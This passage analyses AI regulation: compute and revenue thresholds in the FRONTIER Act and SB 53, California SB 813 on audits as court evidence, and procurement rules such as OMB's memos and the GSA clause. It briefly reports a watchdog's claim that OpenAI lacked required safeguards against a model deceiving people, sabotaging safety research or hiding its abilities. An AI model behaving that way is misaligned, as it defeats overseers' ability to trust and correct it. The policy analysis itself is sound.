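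Revenue shows whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, but reveals little about its models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, describes an "Ilya loophole" in an earlier draft, whose revenue limits would have let a rich laboratory with no sales train frontier models without any obligations under the bill. The name presumably refers to Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The commentary says the new bill closes the loophole because its base tier has no revenue floor.

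The fix is only partial because the safety framework and audit requirements begin in the second tier, which requires both revenue and spending. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion and earned nothing would have to publish information and report incidents, but it would not need a framework or an auditor.

The Kill Switch bill has a similar gap. Read literally, it would exempt a new system until an operator had earned $500 million from it in a year, although people know least about a system when it is new. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

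### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, judged in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker OpenAI model. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and put more effort into later stages of training, such as practice at reasoning through problems. A legal compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

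Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a dangerous skill halves every year, a skill that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 will take 10²⁵ about 3.3 years later (log₂ 10). A model with that skill would then be far below the American threshold.

Compute thresholds can omit two other kinds of compute. One is the compute a model uses while it answers, which UK AISI found can change the capability a test measures. The other is the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model whose answers a developer uses to train a smaller one. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning, but does not expressly count the teacher's training.

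Someone therefore needs the power to change the thresholds. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an Under Secretary of Commerce may raise the compute, revenue and spending limits but not lower them. The official must take account of gains in algorithmic efficiency, but these are mostly a reason to lower the compute limit, since they allow dangerous models to be trained with less compute. Raising it would make sense if computing became so cheap that developers of harmless models started to exceed it. Lowering it would require a new act of Congress.

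*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a federal power to restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would apparently not cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, even if it posed such a risk, because the bill does not define it as a frontier model.

### When the developer sets the threshold

SB 53 leaves the most important thresholds to the companies. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does if they could. The developer must then comply with the framework, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

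A company's opinion about its own model therefore has legal weight. If the company's framework requires special safeguards at a certain level and the company finds that its model is below that level, it doesn't have to apply them. The Attorney General can argue that the company ignored its framework or misrepresented its findings, but not that a sensible company would have set the level lower.

The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that applied in February 2026 had two levels for hacking. A model reached "High" if it removed obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. It reached "Critical" if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers significantly helping people with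 basic technical training to make known kinds of weapon, and the higher one covers helping to make new kinds.

These levels depend on judgment rather than a number like 10²⁶. Someone, usually a company employee, has to decide how much help is "significant" and which targets are "reasonably" well defended. Test results can inform that decision but not settle it. Because each company wrote its own levels, two companies with equally capable models can also be required to apply different safeguards.

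This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a commitment to "appropriate" measures is harder to break than a commitment to a particular safeguard at a particular test score. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act would limit the vagueness somewhat. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own.

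### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as High in biology but not in AI self-improvement. The model was also the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a level that requires additional safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

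Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If the group was right, OpenAI broke its own commitment, which is a violation of SB 53.

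OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said these safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

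The timing is awkward for the part of OpenAI's defence that rests on the wording, because the company published its clarification with the model and not before. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also said the original text did not look ambiguous to him. A court might still accept OpenAI's reading if the text allows it, since companies are entitled to rely on what their documents reasonably mean.

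OpenAI relied on a negative finding about long-range autonomy, though it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and used other tests as proxies. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That makes a finding based only on proxies less convincing, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the ability OpenAI meant. A cautious framework would treat the ability as present until the company had good evidence against it.

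When Nolan reported the dispute on 10 February 2026, there was no official outcome. The Attorney General's office said it could not comment on investigations or confirm or deny that one existed. A ruling for OpenAI could have rested entirely on the phrase "in conjunction with" in its safety report, without any new evidence about the model's autonomy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, stressed that SB 53 requires companies only to choose a plan, be honest about it and follow it.

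### Cheap filters and their possible replacements

The best defence of compute thresholds is that a regulator can apply them before any testing. If only capable models needed testing, someone would have to test every model to find out which ones were capable. A company can estimate compute before training starts, and an outsider can roughly check the estimate from the number of chips. For example, a cluster of 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, needs nearly five months to reach 10²⁶ operations.

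Thresholds also spare small companies the cost of compliance. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says that linking the FRONTIER Act to large AI investments lets smaller innovators get on with building new technology. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier would contain about five companies. A regulator can examine five companies closely, but could not do the same for every chatbot developer.

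This defence works as long as regulators use the threshold only to decide which models to examine first. Wrongly exempting a dangerous model could cause great harm, while wrongly including a harmless one only makes its developer pay for some unnecessary tests and reports. This favours a low threshold with an easy exemption for weak models. The EU's design comes closest, with its lower threshold, its rebuttal procedure and the Commission's power to add models.

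Spending thresholds, as in the FRONTIER Act, are one alternative to relying on compute alone. Spending reflects the size of a company's whole research effort, including work that makes training more efficient. But the bill also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company near the threshold could cross it by testing its models more.

Another alternative is for the government to examine capabilities directly. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, and the agency would look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30.

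The bill must still define which models it covers, so the problem of the first filter reappears in that definition. The bill also allows release if the government misses its deadline. A model that the agency never finished examining could then lawfully go on sale, and customers might not learn whether it had passed. The bill should at least require the developer to disclose that the review was incomplete.

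### The FRONTIER Act in December 2026

Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena, Obernolte told an audience in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress could combine the bill with others for a vote in December.

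The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, and Trahan began changing the bill. The bill's original Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an outline Trahan released on 19 November would let more protective state laws survive. As of 29 November, she had not released the full text.

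*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and sponsors would have to introduce it again.

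The dispute over state law could change which developers need a safety framework. For example, a company might have $600 million in annual revenue, have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and have spent $700 million on AI over three years. California requires such a company to publish and follow a framework. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion. If the original bill displaced California's rule, the company would no longer need a framework. Under Trahan's outline, it probably still would, provided the final text treats California's lower limit as more protective.

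## Audits as evidence in court: California's SB 813

As of late August 2026, California did not require any AI company to hire an independent auditor, although legislators had tried several times to require it, including in an early version of SB 53. Senate Bill 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, covers voluntary audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the company can cite the audit but must still defend its conduct. Under the bill's March 2025 version, a certificate would have defeated almost any injury claim.

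### From immunity to evidence

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In March he replaced the text with a plan for "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), private bodies that the Attorney General would designate to certify AI models and applications. Later versions called such bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). The bill's versions, all collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), changed the legal value of an audit or certificate several times.

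| Date of text | What the auditor or certifier does | Effect in an injury case |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | An MRO certifies the product | Complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| 1 May 2025 | An MRO certifies the product | Presumption that the developer used reasonable care |
| 5 January 2026 | An IVO certifies the product | None stated |
| 16 June 2026 | Auditors apply minimum or advanced state standards | None stated |
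| 2 July 2026 | Auditors apply minimum or advanced state standards | An audit of the system under a published standard is relevant but not conclusive |
| 26 August 2026, signed 9 September | Auditors examine a company's internal controls, and the state designates some auditors as IVOs | An audit under an "identified" standard is relevant but not conclusive |

The June text would have created a state commission to write the two levels of standards. The minimum standards would show whether a system met California law, and the advanced standards would show whether it substantially exceeded its requirements. The text also stated that nothing in it was a state endorsement of any AI system, and this disclaimer remained in the final law.

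The sentence about court cases came from an Assembly committee hearing on 1 July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists it among several changes made in response to feedback, but doesn't identify who asked for it. On 24 August McNerney removed both levels of standards and the commission, whose work the Assembly Appropriations Committee had expected to cost tens of millions of dollars. Six days later the Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 and the Senate passed it 37 to 0.

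### A tenant with carbon monoxide poisoning

Suppose the city that bought the tenants' chatbot is in California. One night, a tenant writes that his carbon monoxide alarm keeps sounding. The chatbot replies that the battery is probably low and explains how to ask the landlord for a new one. He goes to bed, and carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler leaves him with brain damage. He sues the company that made the chatbot.

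Under ordinary negligence law, he has to prove that the company failed to use reasonable care and that this failure caused his injury. His lawyer has the chat log and an expert witness, who will testify that none of the laboratory's 300 test questions described an emergency and that a simple rule for alarms would have made the chatbot tell him to leave the flat.

The text of March 2025 would have created a safe harbour. If an MRO's certificate for the chatbot had been in force that night, the tenant would have lost unless he proved intentional misconduct, and the jury would not have needed to consider the expert's evidence. The defence also covered claims that do not require proof of carelessness, such as some product-defect claims. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the defence would have protected companies that used a certified product as well as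 its developer. The committee gave the example of a firm that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the firm or the developer liable.

Under the May 2025 text, the certificate would have created a presumption that the developer used reasonable care. The tenant could have overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". His expert's testimony would probably have been enough, and the jury would then have decided whether the company had been careful.

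This presumption would have helped the company less than it seems to. A person who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, and presuming care until he produces evidence of carelessness adds little to that burden. The presumption could have mattered in the less common cases where a court infers carelessness from the accident itself. It might also have pushed some tenants into low settlements, because their lawyers would have had to tell them that the law initially favored the company. The Senate Appropriations Committee expected the presumption to complicate trials, and noted that an eight-hour day in court costs about $10,500 in staff time.

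Legal protection therefore fell most in spring 2025, when the complete defence became a presumption. The presumption and the final law differ less in this case because, under both, the jury decides the question of care once the tenant has produced his evidence.

Under the final law, the company gets no presumption. If it had an audit under an identified standard, it can argue that this shows care, and the judge will find it hard to exclude the audit as irrelevant. She could probably still exclude it if she thought it would mislead the jury. The law makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant, but does not make the audit report admissible. A written report is hearsay unless an exception applies, so the company may need to call the auditor as a witness, and the tenant's lawyer could then ask the auditor about the 300 questions.

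The tenant can use the audit too, because under the law it is relevant to the case whichever side it helps. If the auditor had warned that the chatbot handled emergencies badly and the company had done nothing, the audit could be the tenant's best evidence.

The final law also covers more kinds of case than the 2025 versions, which applied only to personal injury and property damage. Those versions would probably not have applied to the claim of a tenant who lost his flat after following bad advice. The final text refers to "harm" in general, and to anyone who develops, modifies or uses an AI system, so the city could cite an audit in its defence.

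### Which audits count

In July, the sentence about court cases applied to an audit "on the system or model", but the August amendments removed those words. Read literally, the law now makes an audit relevant even if it covered another of the company's products, or version 2.1 of the chatbot when the tenant was using version 3.0. The law also sets no limit on the audit's age and does not require a favourable result. A judge could still give such an audit little weight.

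The legislature also changed what a "covered AI audit" examines. On 24 August it was an assessment of whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security under state law. Two days later it became an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could find these adequate without testing the chatbot. As with the EU's first harmonised standard, the result mainly describes how the company works.

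Anthropic supported the bill. In a letter quoted by CalMatters, it says that audits examine internal controls, whereas IVOs can test advanced models themselves and so "check the homework" of developers. The law's definition of an IVO fits this description, since it refers to expertise in assessing the risks of a system or model. But the sentence about court cases mentions only an "audit", so a court will have to decide whether an IVO's technical test counts as one. If it does not, the law expressly makes an audit of paperwork relevant, while the relevance of a technical test, which is better evidence of how the chatbot behaves, depends on the general rules.

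The general rules would probably admit a good technical test anyway. They would also admit many audits that don't meet an identified standard. The new law mainly settles in advance an argument about relevance that companies would usually have won.

The law may not have even this effect for some time, because no audit can meet a standard until someone has identified one. The Government Operations Agency, the state department in charge of the scheme, has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs.

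### Would immunity have made AI safer?

Fathom, the bill's sponsor and main supporter, hoped to become an MRO itself. According to the 2025 text, legal protection would encourage developers to take more care than the law required, because they would have to follow best practice to earn it. It would also attract investment by lowering the risk of lawsuits. Fathom later stressed advantages that do not depend on immunity. It said IVOs could update their tests as fast as the technology changed, put technical experts in charge and create a "race to the top" among companies that wanted a respected certificate. Other states might then accept California's certificates, as they recognise one another's professional licences.

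The Judiciary Committee's analysts thought immunity would have the opposite effect. Suppose, for example, that the chatbot's mistakes cost its maker $2 million a year in damages, and an emergency filter costing $500,000 a year would prevent half of them. A company that has to pay damages would save $1 million by installing the filter, for a net gain of $500,000. A company with immunity would save nothing, so it would install the filter only if its certifier required it or its customers insisted.

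Under immunity, the certifier would therefore have to think of every worthwhile precaution in advance and keep adding new ones. The analysts doubted that any certification process could anticipate all the risks of complex AI systems. They said the bill would set a ceiling on care, since developers would have little economic reason to do more than the certificate required. Companies using a certified system would have a reason not to look for faults, because knowing about them could help someone prove intentional misconduct.

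The analysts also predicted a race to the bottom, with MROs lowering their standards to compete for clients. Fathom expected competition among certifiers too, but disagreed with the analysts about what the customers would want. A company that wants protection in court gets as much from a lenient certificate as from a strict one, and the lenient one is probably cheaper. A strict certificate is worth more to a company that wants buyers' trust, but only if buyers can tell the difference, which the housing official who bought the chatbot could not. The analysts' prediction is more convincing for the version of the bill with full immunity.

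The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, objected that courts did not need the new defence. They argued that a company that followed good MRO standards could already say that doing so showed reasonable care, and that people harmed by a product should not lose their claims because the standards were poor. The final law comes close to this position.

A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute argued that, under the March text, a developer would not be liable if its armed AI drone accidentally brought down a passenger plane, as long as an MRO's certification of the system was in force. The coalition said this would be true even if the Attorney General had already taken steps to withdraw the MRO's designation.

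A group of academics and civil society experts supported the 2025 bill for a different reason. They argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could write better rules while remaining accountable to the government. This is a good argument for using independent experts, but that can be done without granting immunity. The committee's analysts called independent evaluation "a strong policy aim" and suggested that the trust of consumers and government buyers might be enough incentive.

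The drawback of the final law is that it gives companies little legal benefit for being audited. A company that feared lawsuits might have paid a lot for the March 2025 certificate. It will pay less for a document that its opponents can also use in court, unless customers want it or another law requires it.

### The software companies' objections

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed the bill until the end. In its letter of 25 August, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), it welcomed the removal of the commission and its standards but criticised the rest of the bill.

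One objection concerned the word "identified". Courts must treat an audit as relevant if it followed a standard identified under the law, but the law does not specify who identifies a standard, by what procedure, or how a court should decide whether the standard fits the system in dispute. This objection is correct and applies to the final text. The agency must identify and consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, and working groups must advise on identifying standards, but it is unclear whether a standard that the agency considered and rejected counts as "identified". The chatbot company and the tenant could argue about this for months before a jury heard any evidence about the alarm.

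The Business Software Alliance also feared that companies would buy audits out of caution. Nobody needs an audit to develop or use AI in California under the law, but a company that expects lawsuits may feel it needs one anyway. The group asked for a rule that the absence of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The legislature did not add that rule, and the law provides only that failing to meet a standard does not create liability on its own.

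The tenant's lawyer could therefore tell the jury that two competitors had paid for audits and this company had not. But lawyers can make this argument without SB 813, because what other firms in an industry do is ordinary evidence of what reasonable care requires. The pressure to buy audits will depend more on how many companies have them than on the wording of this law. That pressure could burden small developers if audits become common and remain expensive.

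The group's broadest objection was that California's legislature should decide which uses of AI need an independent check before the state designates people to carry out the checks. In the meantime, companies could assess the likely effects of their own systems and manage the risks. In the chatbot case, this would leave the tenant with evidence produced by the company he is suing.

Business groups had made almost the opposite argument against a companion bill, AB 1405, objecting that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures, no professional rules and too few resources. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded from this that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules on who may conduct them and how. Legislators can do neither if they must wait for auditors before requiring audits, and for required audits before setting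 rules for auditors. SB 813 at least starts on those rules, though it risks approving methods that soon prove poor.

TechNet, another industry group, warned of conflicting rules across the country, citing a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, each with its own assumptions. Fathom hopes other states will accept California's certificates, but that depends on those states agreeing about what a good audit is. SB 813 no longer contains a common standard they could adopt, though it requires the agency to align its criteria with existing auditing standards as far as practicable.

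### The status of the auditor

Under the final law, the state grants IVO status to auditors, not to AI systems. An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider the applicant's technical staff, ability to assess risks, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses, although an IVO may charge those companies market rates. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for instance over false statements in an audit report or poor cybersecurity.

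The Business Software Alliance objected that applicants need no minimum experience, accreditation or independent proof that their methods work. It added that a state designation can by itself convey credibility to customers, courts and the public. The agency could still set stricter conditions in its criteria, but if it doesn't, two IVOs of very different quality will have the same designation.

The law's disclaimer does little about this. The agency must state on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. This is technically accurate, because the state will have approved only the auditor. But a company can truthfully advertise that a California-designated organisation examined its chatbot, and SB 813 does not require the disclaimer to appear in the advertisement or the audit report.

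The companion bill covers AI auditors more generally and became law on the same day as SB 813, under the title "auditors: registration", according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The 2025 version would have had auditors enroll with the Government Operations Agency and follow minimum standards in audits under state laws, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That year, amendments in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened whistleblower protection and further limited staff moves between auditors and the companies they audit. Such rules could help a jury judge an auditor's independence, but not whether the auditor tested the chatbot with an emergency.

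SB 813 makes some information about an IVO's work public. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarising its standards and methods, from which it may redact trade secrets and security details. The report does not have to cover individual audits. The injured tenant could read it to learn how the auditor generally works, but he would have to sue and demand the company's documents to find out what happened in the audit of his chatbot.

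Illinois's SB 315 requires more detail in audits of the largest developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, each audit report must list material deviations from the law's requirements, describe the auditor's method and the information reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer has to publish only a high-level summary, but the full report contains more than the single fact that SB 813 makes relevant. A jury given such a report could see what the auditor had examined and left out.

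## Evaluation results as conditions of government purchasing

A purchasing official has to judge an audit before anyone has used the system and without a court order for the supplier's documents, whereas a jury sees the audit after someone has suffered harm. The official does have leverage, because a supplier that refuses to provide the full test report may lose the contract. But many purchasing rules let officials accept much less than the full report.

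### From the tender to daily use

Suppose the city housing office buys its tenants' chatbot through a public tender. A test can affect the purchase at five points. The tender may require bidders to hold a certificate, and each bidder signs a statement that it meets the requirements. The contract makes parts of that statement binding and provides remedies if the supplier breaches them. When the chatbot arrives, the office can run an acceptance test before it pays, and it can monitor the replies once tenants use the service.

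| Step | What the buyer often sees | What would show her the test's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tender requirement | Yes or no: the bidder has a certificate | The report, with the version, questions and settings |
| Supplier's statement | Yes or no, with a signature | A statement that names the version on offer |
| Contract clause | A promise and a remedy | A right to see test records and run tests |
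| Acceptance test | Her own results | A record of the questions and settings she used |
| Monitoring | Complaints, if anyone collects them | Regular samples of real conversations |

Officials have good reasons to like yes-or-no requirements. They treat all bidders alike, take minutes to check, and make it hard for a losing bidder to claim that the official was biased. Reports take expertise to read, and two bidders' reports may be impossible to compare because their laboratories asked different questions. But the official chooses a supplier during the first two steps, when she often sees only a "yes". She doesn't learn how the chatbot behaves until the last two, when changing suppliers costs more.

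An acceptance test can be small and still useful. If a chatbot gives harmful advice in 5% of long conversations in Turkish or Arabic, a test of 60 of these conversations has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

### Testing under the US purchasing memo

Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, govern how those agencies buy AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22, sets out the general rules and covers contracts from tenders that agencies issued on or after 30 September 2025.

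M-25-22 requires agencies to test the systems on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" when they evaluate proposals. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. For its independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should be as close as possible to the data the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to them. An agency that does all this avoids leaked questions and questions unlike those of real users, two of the main weaknesses of public benchmarks.

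An agency may instead let the vendor do the testing. It must then monitor the vendor closely and require it to give the agency results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". The contract must describe the vendor's test procedures and must not prevent the agency from sharing the results internally.

It is unclear how many officials will do so, since the phrases about practicability let a busy agency skip the difficult parts. The memo also sets no scores. Each agency chooses its own measures, and Vought tells agencies to consider whether those measures reflect what they need before offering bonuses for good results. The rules exclude national security systems and common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text.

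Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on people, including their access to housing. Software that ranks applicants for public housing would fall into this category, but a chatbot that explains leases probably would not. Under a companion memo, M-25-21, agencies must stop or pause high-impact AI that does not meet minimum practices. According to the National Law Review, they must also publish any waivers and the reasons for them.

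### Documents required for "unbiased AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), also known as memo M-26-04, gives agencies instructions for carrying it out. The language models they buy must follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires answers to be accurate and to state any uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools, and developers may not intentionally build political judgments into them unless users ask for those judgments or can readily see them.

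In every tender for a language model, agencies must request at least these four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which is the developer's summary of training, risks and often test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

A vendor could supply all four items without showing any bias test results. Its model card might contain only mathematics and programming scores, and a general e-mail inbox satisfies the fourth item. M-26-04 also requires agencies to obtain enough information to determine whether a model complies, so a careful official could decide that these documents are insufficient. The official can then request "enhanced" documentation, which includes the vendor's bias evaluations and its methods. This second tier is optional, and neither tier has a pass mark.

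The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model’s political bias* missed the distinction and presented the measurement as a duty for vendors. By contrast, Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. Her reading is closer to the text, which requires agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they need to do so before extending one.

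The documents have more legal force than the scores. Agencies should label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label also matters under the False Claims Act, because a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to payment can owe the government three times its loss. A cautious vendor will therefore hand over documents it has already published and promise as little as possible about the model's future answers.

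Many agencies buy models through resellers, which may know little about how the developer trained or tested them. Vought accepts that the available information will then depend on the developer's cooperation. The official at the end of a long supply chain may thus receive the least evidence, even though each company in the chain may have added instructions or filters that change the model's answers. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

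### Developers' own tests of political even-handedness

M-26-04 gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias evaluation. Anthropic had published such a test a month earlier, in November 2025. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair approaching a topic from opposing political sides. It used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade whether a model had treated both requests with equal care. Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

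OpenAI had published a different test in October 2025, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed signs of political bias. An official who received both documents could not rank the two companies' models by comparing Anthropic's 94% with OpenAI's 0.01%, because Anthropic's figure comes from requests it wrote to be political and OpenAI's comes from ordinary traffic, most of which is not about politics.

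Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions from its consumer app, but an agency that accesses Claude through a reseller's product will probably use different instructions, and the 94% figure does not cover that product.

Such scores also don't quite measure what the neutrality principle forbids. The principle concerns what developers do intentionally, but a model's outputs can be lopsided because of its training texts. Even-handedness can also conflict with truth-seeking. If one of two paired requests rests on a false claim, a model that argues both sides equally well will look neutral even though it is wrong. The scores are useful for finding models that need a closer look, such as the one at 66%, but they would make a poor pass mark.

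### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, has its own contract clause for language models, in effect since 19 October 2026. The first of two drafts, from March, would have applied to all contracts for AI capabilities (Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026)). The final clause applies only if language-model functions are a material feature of what the government is buying and government data go into or come out of the model. It covers chatbots and AI-enabled document tools (Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026)).

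GSA's final text dropped much of what the drafts would have required contractors to prove. The June draft required contractors to evaluate system outputs regularly against verified factual sources, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). It also banned them from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model through its training data or instructions. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts. The final clause replaces the whole framework with a single duty, as described in Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts.

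A contractor can make reasonable efforts and still deliver an inaccurate model, so a bad test score does not by itself prove that the contractor broke this promise. But according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. It does not have to show that the model fell below a pass mark. Suppliers may dislike not knowing in advance what the government will test, but secret questions are harder to train for.

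A contractor must vet subcontractors that handle government data, and can show that it did so with their signed statements and existing audit or certification documents (The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026)). It can therefore reuse an audit from another context, much as a company might in a California court under SB 813. This is often sensible for data security, because a data centre's locks and passwords protect all its customers. It works less well for a model's answers, which depend on how each customer uses the model.

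According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause also requires the contractor to make a summary of the recorded steps available when a model works in several steps, for instance by searching documents before it answers. The summary does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning, but an official investigating a bad answer could learn from it that the chatbot had consulted an outdated lease, which no certificate would show. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, so these terms may change.

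### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since revised, applies when federal departments use software to make or support administrative decisions about people. It covers systems they buy as well as systems they build.

The department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the resulting score places the system at one of four levels. Outside experts must review systems at Level II and above, and a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. At every level, the department must test its data for unintended bias before launch. If the software is proprietary, the government keeps a right to access and test it for purposes such as audits and court cases.

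The score measures the project's risk, not the software's performance, but legal thresholds still apply to it. Level II ends at 50%. The department also earns points for precautions such as consultation and documentation, and if it earns at least 80% of them, the tool deducts 15% of the risk score. A raw score of 55% then falls to 46.75%, which moves the system from Level III to Level II. The department could then let the system decide cases without a human, although nobody has shown that it makes fewer mistakes. The precautions may well reduce the risk, but a test would be better evidence of that.

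Canada is more transparent. Departments must publish the completed assessment and at least a plain-language summary of the expert review before launch, so a rejected applicant can read both without going to court.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 cover

Bidders often answer questions about AI safety with evidence about their company, such as certification to ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard from 2023 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing its AI. A certification body checks, for example, whether the company assesses risks, trains its staff and corrects its mistakes. An annex lists 38 controls, some of which the company may leave out if it records its reasons.

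Testing is among these controls, but the company sets its own criteria. The chatbot's maker could decide that up to 5% of replies may be harmful, measure 4%, document the result and release the product. An auditor might question that limit, but the standard contains no figure that would justify overruling it. The certificate may also cover only one division of the company, so a buyer should read its statement of scope first.

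SOC 2 is an American reporting framework for companies that handle other people's data. An accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every examination covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months.

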